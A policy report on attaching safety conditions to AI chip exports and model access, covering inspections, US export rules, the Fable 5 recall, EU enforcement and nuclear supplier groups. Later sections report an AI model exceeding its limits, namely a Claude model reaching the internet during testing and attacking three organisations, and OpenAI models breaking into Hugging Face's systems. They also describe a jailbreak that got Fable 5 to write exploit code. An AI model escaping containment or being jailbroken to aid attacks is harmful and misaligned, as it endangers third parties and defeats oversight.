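Stricter inspectors catch more cheats but deter less, because they also punish so many honest members. Requiring a second check slightly weakens deterrence but makes the club's accusations much more credible, which matters if other members have to give up sales to act on them. The checks have to be independent, because two teams that rely on the same faulty registry will make the same mistake. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest running separate systems whose reliability depends on different equipment.

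The weak safety test gives developers little reason to be careful, because it fails 40% of unsafe developers but also 30% of safe ones. Nobody knows the real error rates of today's safety evaluations, partly because there is no agreed way to tell which developers were safe. That uncertainty is a good reason not to make access to 100,000 chips depend on one score. A failed test could instead lead to a closer inspection or delay part of the order.

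### What inspectors would learn

A thorough inspection can reveal trade secrets, military work and the weak points of a data centre. Harack and colleagues describe this conflict between openness and security as the central political problem for some agreements. The neutral data centre would reduce it, since inspectors could learn whether a job followed the rules without seeing the job itself. Governments can also keep AI chips in separate buildings from sensitive military equipment, so that inspections reveal less.

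Such methods are less helpful for judging a company's safety practices, because an assessor has to read internal documents and talk to staff. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on unusually broad access to estimate how much AI was accelerating the company's research. According to the assessment, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep out information that could speed up other AI developers.

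That worry is reasonable, because an audit that taught every competitor how to move faster would make the race worse. Removing the evidence still leaves outsiders relying on METR's word. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on it. But a foreign government deciding whether to sell chips would be relying on an assessor it didn't choose and evidence it couldn't see. Full access would not have settled everything either. METR reported that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together.

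An assessor can also need a lot of material that never becomes public. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it received answers to more than two dozen questions and a draft of an internal review. The risk report relied substantially on private evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests.

### Who would do the auditing

Independent auditing of AI companies has recently moved from proposals towards practice. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the AI safety newsletter *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary and include internal controls, audits and oversight by company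 boards. Axios summarised the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company. They would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. These figures include how much AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to provide for evaluators with employee-like access, according to *On Dario’s Second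 Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

An evaluator who works inside the company for months is harder to fool than one who visits for a week, but she may also become friendly with the people she assesses. A company that hires and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one or replace a strict one. If the audit decides who gets chips, the government issuing the licence could choose the auditor and charge the company for the audit.

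How much an audit proves depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance. According to Ansari, the highest includes short-notice inspections, testing samples of hardware until they break, and continuous monitoring for deliberate deception. A rival government would want roughly these checks, but according to the proposal, they aren't yet feasible.

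Officials could meanwhile ask for things that an ordinary auditor can confirm: that the developer ran the agreed tests on the model it released, that outside testers got the access and time they were promised, and that the developer reported incidents on time. A developer could do all these things and still release a dangerous model. But two competent auditors would usually agree on whether it had done them, and a developer that failed would know what to change.

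## What conditions do governments already attach to AI chips?

The United States has more control than any other government over who gets advanced AI chips, and since 2024 it has imposed about thirty conditions on buying them. Most are meant to keep chips and models away from China, and some favour American companies. None clearly requires anyone to develop AI safely.

### Approving data centres in advance

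In October 2024, the US Commerce Department began letting foreign data centres apply for advance approval to receive chips. Suppliers could ship to an approved data centre, or "validated end user", without a separate licence for each order. Data centres in any country where chips needed a licence could apply, except in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) required data centres applying for approval to list their current and likely customers, disclose dealings with organisations on US blacklists, and describe their guards, computer security, staff checks and suppliers. They also had to explain how much computing power each kind of use would need. Once approved, a data centre would report twice a year on its chips, its customers and what those customers were doing. US officials could inspect the site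 and suspend or revoke the approval.

Officials also considered whether the data centre's own government had given assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. This is the closest any of the US rules comes to a safety condition, but the department's explanation doesn't define "safe". A government could probably have met this condition by promising to prevent smuggling.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

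The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. Officials would have judged applications by destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the buyer accepted (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

The rule sorted countries into three tiers: eighteen allies could buy almost freely, most other countries were capped at about 50,000 chips each through 2027, and embargoed countries could buy almost nothing. According to a White House fact sheet, a government could double its cap by aligning its export controls, clean-energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. The imagined order for 100,000 chips would have used up the entire doubled cap.

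The rules were lighter for small orders, up to a limit of 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" per buyer per year, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). An H100 scores about 15,800 on this US measure of chip speed, so the limit was roughly 1,700 H100s a year.

A company that wanted far more chips could have applied to become a validated end user, under stricter rules. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources*, it would have had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and requirements on ownership, staff and suppliers. American cloud companies with worldwide approval would have had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

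The rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Open-weight models were exempt. Cloud companies were expected to ask customers whether they planned to export models trained on the companies' chips, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

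The department justified these conditions partly on safety grounds. It warned that AI could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and quoted a presidential memorandum on harm that could occur "even without malicious intent". But the conditions didn't address those dangers directly. A developer could have complied while training a model that would help anyone make a chemical weapon, as long as it guarded the model's weights.

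Chip companies and US allies had objected to the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the department told its officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). Nobody ever had to comply, so the rule provides no evidence of how many buyers would have accepted its conditions.

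### Individual deals in the Gulf

The Trump administration instead negotiated with some large buyers one at a time. The week it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it announced an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates. According to the White House, the Emirates promised to protect American technology against diversion, and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

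In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It required them to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify these in its announcement.

The Emirates' promise to match its own data centres with American ones could cost billions of dollars. Testing models for safety before release would cost far less, so the United States could probably have asked for that too, at least from a rich buyer with no leading AI developer that testing would slow down.

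### Selling H200s to China

Until January 2026, US officials normally refused licences to send China the H200, a version of Nvidia's H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets them consider each application on its merits if the exporter can show that:

- American customers won't have to wait longer for chips, and the order won't take factory capacity away from them.
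- China will receive no more than half as much computing power from that type of chip as American customers have received.
- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use.
- The buyer checks who its customers are, and has named any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
- Cloud companies and their customers won't pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without US permission.
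- The buyer has described how it protects the site.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment.

The laboratory doesn't test any AI. It measures the chips to make sure that they are no faster than the exporter claimed.

The volume limit depends on how many chips American customers have received, not on the buyer's conduct. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive up to 500,000. In the same month, the United States added a financial condition, a 25% tariff on H200s passing through the country on their way to foreign customers.

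Read literally, the condition on model weights would stop a Chinese company that rented H200s from publishing an open-weight model trained on them, unless US officials agreed. Of all these conditions, this one most directly affects how a developer releases AI. Yet the officials would not have to consider whether the model was dangerous, and could refuse simply because a rival would benefit.

The rule doesn't require Chinese buyers of H200s to agree to inspections, whereas the 2024 programme required validated data centres in friendlier countries to accept visits from US inspectors. The buyers do have to describe their security, and officials can check the exporter's claims by any method they choose.

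### Chinese companies outside China

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company based in China, even for use in another country. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into a worldwide licensing system. When the government stopped enforcing that system, some companies apparently thought the older requirement had ended too. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that it still applies. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes the pause as narrower than some in the industry may have assumed.

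Renting was still legal. The bureau had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The rule announced on 16 November 2026 therefore restricts renting by controlling chip exports. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance, the threshold of about 760 H100s described earlier.

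An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among several data centres that share resources, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The limit also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive. Existing data centres that miss the 90-day deadline for a licence "face future export restrictions", so the main threat is to their next chip delivery.

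The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, because the government doesn't consider them the same threat to national security. A data centre that relies on this exemption has to know what its customers are running, as well as who they are.

The second part of the rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers more likely than most countries to let chips be diverted. If Malaysia's government placed the imagined order for 100,000 chips, the exporter would need a licence. If an American cloud company ordered them for a building in Malaysia, the sale would be exempt unless the company served Chinese customers on a large scale. Stan describes monthly reports as the condition for this exemption. Neither buyer would have to show how it tests its models.

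The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in effect obliges governments, too, not to tolerate evasion, warning that countries that do could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse status in the US export-control system. Singapore responded that it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

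### How many of the conditions concern safety?

The table sorts the main conditions by purpose. "Commercial" covers those that favour American customers, companies or investment.

| Measure | Safety | Security | Commercial | Political |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre approvals, 2024 | Assurance of "safe and secure use", undefined | Site protection; staff and user screening; reports on customers and use; inspections; no banned suppliers | None | Host government's own export controls |
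| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | None | National caps; data-centre standards; licences for closed model weights | Half of American cloud companies' compute stays at home | Country tiers; larger caps for aligned governments |
| Gulf approvals, 2025 | None | Site protection; reporting | Investment in US data centres | None |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | None | No military or weapons use; customer checks; list of remote users; limits on sharing weights; site protection; chip tests | American customers first; no loss of factory capacity; volume limit | None |
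| Guidance, May 2026 | None | Licences for Chinese-owned buyers anywhere | None | None |
| Interim rule, November 2026 | None | Licences to serve Chinese companies; licences for five countries | Easier terms for American companies | Penalties for governments that tolerate evasion |

That makes 19 security conditions, six commercial ones, four political ones and one that might concern safety. The totals depend on how one divides the rules, and some conditions have more than one purpose. The H200 volume limit, for example, also keeps China's computing power below that of the United States. None of the conditions requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, let outsiders check its safeguards or slow down.

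### Could a safety agreement reuse this machinery?

Security rules might still be a useful first step, as they are in Belfield's plan. The United States has already built some of what a safety agreement would need, including an application process, regular reports, inspections and a way to withdraw approval. Officials could ask validated data centres to include safety-test results in their twice-yearly reports. Officials could also define "safe use", for instance by requiring the buyer's government to license large training runs.

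The H200 rule is a partial model for independent auditing. The laboratory that tests the chips can't have a financial stake in the buyer, the exporter or anyone else involved in the sale, and can't earn anything from the sale except its testing fee. The government can disqualify a laboratory at any time, after which exporters that use it lose access to case-by-case review until they find another. Similar rules would make it harder for an AI company to choose a lenient auditor, but not impossible, since the H200 rule still lets the exporter choose the laboratory. The larger difficulty is that a model's safety is much harder to measure than a chip's speed.

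Learning to catch smugglers also doesn't teach officials to judge AI models. Export rules mostly miss the developers of the most capable models, which are American companies that train many of them on chips that never leave the United States. A safety condition on exports would apply to a Malaysian start-up but not to OpenAI's data centres in Texas. Belfield's suggestion that governments also regulate large users of chips at home would fill this gap, but it would take a domestic law or licence, and the export rules provide little of what either would need.

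The existing rules show that suppliers and data centres can collect detailed information about customers on a government's behalf. This would save some of the work of tracking chips and their users under a safety agreement, but much less of the work of evaluating models.

### What the reversals cost

A buyer that accepts expensive conditions needs to trust the supplier to keep its side of the bargain. Malaysia has had reason to doubt this. In January 2025, the United States planned to cap Malaysia's chip purchases. It dropped the cap in May, and most buyers there could order chips without a licence. In November 2026, they needed licences again. A Malaysian data centre that had spent money to meet the AI Diffusion Rule's security standards got no benefit from that spending under the later rules.

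The law behind these controls calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely", but the November rule took effect three days after the announcement, without prior public comment. Agencies often reserve that procedure for emergencies, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control bureau that has to apply the rule, acknowledged in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, not the bureau. Morrison Foerster says some claims in the rule about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal are contestable.

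In the earlier example of a country deciding whether to join a club, the club's chips and models were worth $6 billion a year more than the alternatives. Suppose the country had to spend $5 billion on safety work at the start of the year. It would join if it trusted the supplier completely. If it saw a 30% chance that the supplier would withhold the benefits, their expected value would fall to $4.2 billion and the country would stay out.

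Relaxing export rules can also undo safety conditions. Under a regulation that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in 2024, a validated data centre no longer has to meet the conditions on its chips once those chips stop needing a licence. If a safety agreement used the same clause, a government that lifted its licence requirement to please exporters would also release all buyers from their safety promises, even though they would still be using the chips.

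Chip companies and several US partners welcomed the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, so reversals aren't always a sign of bad faith. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls on China. A company with many Chinese customers could have predicted the November rule, but a Brazilian buyer with no Chinese customers would have found it harder to predict that it would need a licence.

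Congress could make the conditions more durable by putting them into law. The Chip Security Act, which was still before Congress in April 2026, would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies serve American customers before selling to China and other rivals. Congress left it out of the final defence bill in December 2025, but the H200 rule adopted a similar condition a month later. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring cloud access under export controls, but cloud access remained largely outside those controls until the November rule.

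These bills cover security and commerce, not how developers test or release models. A law would also be harder to update than an agency's rule, so any computing threshold in it could soon become outdated as algorithms improve.

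## Has access to a market ever depended on a model's safety?

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two AI models because of a reported flaw in one model's safeguards. It lifted the restrictions 18 days later, after the developer repaired the flaw and accepted several conditions. This is the closest any government has come to making access depend on safety. The European Union has since gained the power to take dangerous models off its market, though in early December it was still assessing two companies' answers to its questions.

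### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everybody, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Chow (2026) reports in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that this was the first export control on specific AI models.

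The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, or a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several weaknesses in software and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

On 26 June, the department let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

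### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic objected that weaker models could do the same things. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same weaknesses in the company's tests. All eight of the other models it tried could write the same demonstration code. If Anthropic was right, the order denied foreigners very little, since they could have used a Chinese model that the US government had no power to withdraw.

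Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that conclusion. The government's side comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that officials may have feared a China-linked group would use the jailbreak, but this rests on anonymous sources.

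In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told members of Congress that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks" and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation handled such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says researchers at that centre tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that opinion covered the original safeguards, Anthropic could probably have repaired the flaw while people kept using the model. But only Anthropic has reported the centre's opinion, and even strong safeguards can have flaws worth fixing.

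The ban on foreigners was also an odd response to a flaw that an American criminal could exploit just as easily. It became a full recall only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from the rest. Legally, the order was a security condition because it limited who could use the technology. But the government wanted Anthropic to repair a safeguard against misuse, which makes the repair a safety condition.

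### What it took to get the models back

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests to the main model and its answers. It blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, but even a small error rate could affect many people. Suppose 100 out of every million coding requests use the jailbreak, and the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 1% of the rest. It would stop about 99 attempts at misuse and about 10,000 harmless requests. Many of those harmless requests would come from programmers trying to repair software, because fixing a weakness and attacking it both start with finding it.

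*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached three conditions to lifting the controls. Anthropic had to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

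Anthropic published a more detailed list of its own commitments:

- Officials will get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and can test both the models and their safeguards before a broad release.
- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for government testing and joint research.
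- It will help develop a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Some of this was already happening, since Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. None of the commitments sets a test score a model must reach or requires Anthropic to slow down.

The government demanded little for such a powerful threat. Anthropic was valued at more than $900 billion and had recently filed to sell shares to the public (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). It repaired a safeguard in less than three weeks while its best model was offline. The government didn't ask it to delay its next model by six months, which would have cost far more.

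### Fast, private and without a standard

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they can choose together with officials. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft.

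The executive order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licences for releasing AI models. The Commerce Department imposed one anyway, using its separate powers over exports. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary route. Developers may therefore not feel free to decline. OpenAI went along with officials' request that month to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process less than optimal.

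The department acted so quickly because the law lets it tell a single company, in a private letter, that it needs a licence. Kessler said this didn't require the review by other departments that licence applications usually go through. A fast procedure would be valuable in a real emergency, and Anthropic closed access within hours, while a ban on chip sales takes far longer to have its full effect. However, a letter could not have recalled an open-weight model, because people would already have downloaded copies.

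The department acted quickly but explained little. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick what evidence the department had used, whether it had tested other models in the same way, and what would persuade it to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent all jailbreaks, so recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every company that way.

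Politics made the lack of a standard more damaging. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reported speculation that the government was singling the company out. A published standard would have let outsiders check whether the government was treating Anthropic like its rivals.

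Anthropic is now drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four questions:

1. How much does the jailbreak add to what people can already do with other tools?
2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
4. How easily could someone find the technique?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. A scale like this could help officials decide when to act, but they would need to set the thresholds themselves because the companies drafting it sell the models it would apply to.

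The legal basis was also weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet barred foreigners of every nationality. Moreover, a person who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers, not the model, and the bureau had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar argument. A permanent system of safety conditions would need a firmer legal basis. Anthropic itself supports a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process.

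### India asks for a promise

Foreign customers lost access because of a dispute they had no part in. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the US government's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI.

India raised the matter with US officials at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to build AI supply chains without China. S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's technology ministry, said the Americans assured India that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*). Five days after Krishnan's statement, Lutnick reserved the right in his letter to restrict the same models again. An Indian bank that relied on Fable 5 would have good reason to keep a second supplier.

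American companies have a similar problem if they employ foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find out which of their tools relied on the models, including indirectly, and which foreign staff used them (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A company that has done this can switch models more easily next time. In the earlier inequality, that raises *s*, the share of benefits a customer can replace, so each use of the kill switch may make the next less effective.

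### The European Union's route

The EU's AI Act sets out in advance what companies must do to sell general-purpose AI models in the EU. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also meet safety conditions. According to Nemko Digital, a compliance adviser, they must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, test their models, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the data centres that hold them. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

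The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It prefers to begin with technical discussions, but if those fail, it can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, and require a company to reduce a risk. Its strongest measure is to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a company offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and take no further action (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Anthropic's deal with Lutnick was similar, but the EU wrote its procedure into law before any dispute arose.

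The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can also be liable for failing to properly supply requested information.

For an expensive safety condition, though, a fine is a much weaker threat than losing the market. Suppose a developer has yearly sales of $50 billion, 17% of them in the EU. Complying with a condition that cut its sales by 11.5%, as in the earlier example, would cost it $5.75 billion a year. The largest fine would be $1.5 billion, so paying it would be cheaper than complying, unless the Commission fined the developer repeatedly. Losing the EU market would cost it $8.5 billion a year, so complying would be cheaper.

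The EU also offers a small reward for cooperating. Companies that sign its voluntary code of practice can expect more trust from the Commission and fewer requests for information than companies that don't, such as Meta. This reward costs the EU almost nothing, but it won't persuade a company to do anything expensive.

The law may be harder to enforce than its text suggests. The unit that uses the new powers had 36 people in July, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Christoph cites a report recommending at least 160 by 2030. The United States might also retaliate. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

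The first real test began when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed an incident. OpenAI reported in July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August and asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail in October (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

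On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers them. If it doesn't, the EU could keep a dangerous model off its market but not act against it while its developer was testing it. Keeping a model off the market is a poor way to control it if it can do harm before anyone sells it.

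### Who gets into Project Glasswing?

Companies can also decide for themselves who gets a powerful model. In April 2026, Anthropic judged an early version of Mythos too dangerous for general release because it was good at finding weaknesses in software. Instead, it invited selected companies and institutions to use the model for defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Wingrove and Metz, about 200 companies had access by early June, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft.

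Members could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had a comparable model. This head start is most useful in the first months, because other developers soon catch up.

A private company had something that governments wanted and couldn't demand. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the US government's cyberdefence agency got full access to the preview only in June. The EU asked for access for months before Anthropic agreed, also in June. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission had warned that its new powers would let it obtain access from August if necessary. The warning may have helped, although by then Anthropic had several reasons to want good relations with regulators.

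Anthropic chooses Glasswing's members for defensive work, and its main condition is on how they use the model. Members such as Google and Microsoft also develop AI, but the programme is not designed to judge how safely they do it. Anthropic could ask members that build their own frontier models to publish safety tests in return for access. But these companies would have the least reason to agree, because they are the most able to build a substitute.

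Since June, Anthropic has no longer decided alone who can use Mythos 5. The American organisations that regained access on 26 June needed the US government's approval. When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still working with officials to restore access for other members, including those abroad. A foreign hospital or power company could meet all of Anthropic's requirements and still have to wait for the US government.

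## How well have nuclear, missile and Cold War supplier groups worked?

In a supplier group, states that sell a sensitive technology agree on who may buy it and on what terms. These groups have made nuclear weapons and long-range missiles slower and more expensive to acquire, and they probably helped end a few weapons programmes. But they have seldom stopped a government that badly wanted a weapon and could find a seller outside the group. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement and O'Keefe's Chips for Peace both borrow from nuclear arrangements, so it matters which parts of those arrangements worked.

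| Group | Members | How it decides | What buyers face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 | 48 | Consensus | Inspection of all their nuclear sites |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, since 1987 | 35 | Consensus | Almost certain refusal of large missiles, case-by-case review of parts |
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | 17 by the end | Any member could veto an exception | A ban on listed goods for communist countries |
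| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | 42 | Consensus on the list, but each member decides its own sales | Whatever the seller's government asks |

None of the four rests on a treaty or can punish anyone itself. They all rely on their members' export laws.

### How India's bomb led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a Canadian reactor and a plant that used American technology. Both suppliers had meant their exports for peaceful use. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, uses archives to show how India had played its suppliers off against one another. In 1955, while the United States was arranging a reactor near Bombay, the head of India's nuclear programme accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials later made sure the Americans heard what the Soviet Union could offer. Britain feared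 losing out to France and the United States, so it gave India the design for a better reactor than the French had proposed. With suppliers competing in this way, one that insisted on strict inspections risked losing the order.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, offered countries help with civilian nuclear energy if they promised not to build weapons. India never signed it. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States, the Soviet Union and other suppliers set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France, a major seller that had also stayed out of the treaty, joined after US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger promised that the group would act only by consensus, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*.

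Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants, which can produce the explosive material for a bomb, to countries that didn't have them, but they kept selling reactors. Buyers must guard what they buy, promise not to use it for weapons, and ask permission before passing it on, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that no material goes missing.

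At first the group let buyers keep some of their nuclear sites closed to inspectors. It did not make sales of nuclear equipment depend on "full-scope safeguards" until 1992, 18 years after India's test. Under these safeguards, inspectors cover everything nuclear in the buyer's country, including what the country built itself. France had opposed this condition in the 1970s, but members agreed to it after the Gulf War of 1991 exposed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. For the imagined order of 100,000 chips, the equivalent would be inspecting every large data centre in the buyer's country, not just the one receiving the chips.

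To stop buyers from shopping around, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell each other when they refuse a sale, and are expected not to approve a similar one. But a member can ignore the others. In January 2001 Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India, although 32 of the 34 members had declared that this would break Russia's commitments. Russia cited safety issues, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. China has also exported nuclear equipment to Pakistan, which doesn't accept full inspections. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) suggested that the United States might be losing its tight control of the group.

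### Did it stop anyone?

South Korea is the best evidence for the group. It began seeking the means to build a nuclear bomb after the United States decided in 1969 to reduce its military presence abroad. It wanted reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France, and American analysts thought it could have a weapon within ten years. The United States persuaded France to withdraw its offer in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. The United States also threatened to end all nuclear trade with South Korea and to withhold financing for reactors it had already sold there. South Korea started to back down in January 1976 and had given up by 1981. Few countries depended on American help as much as South Korea did, so this is weaker evidence of how a rival would respond.

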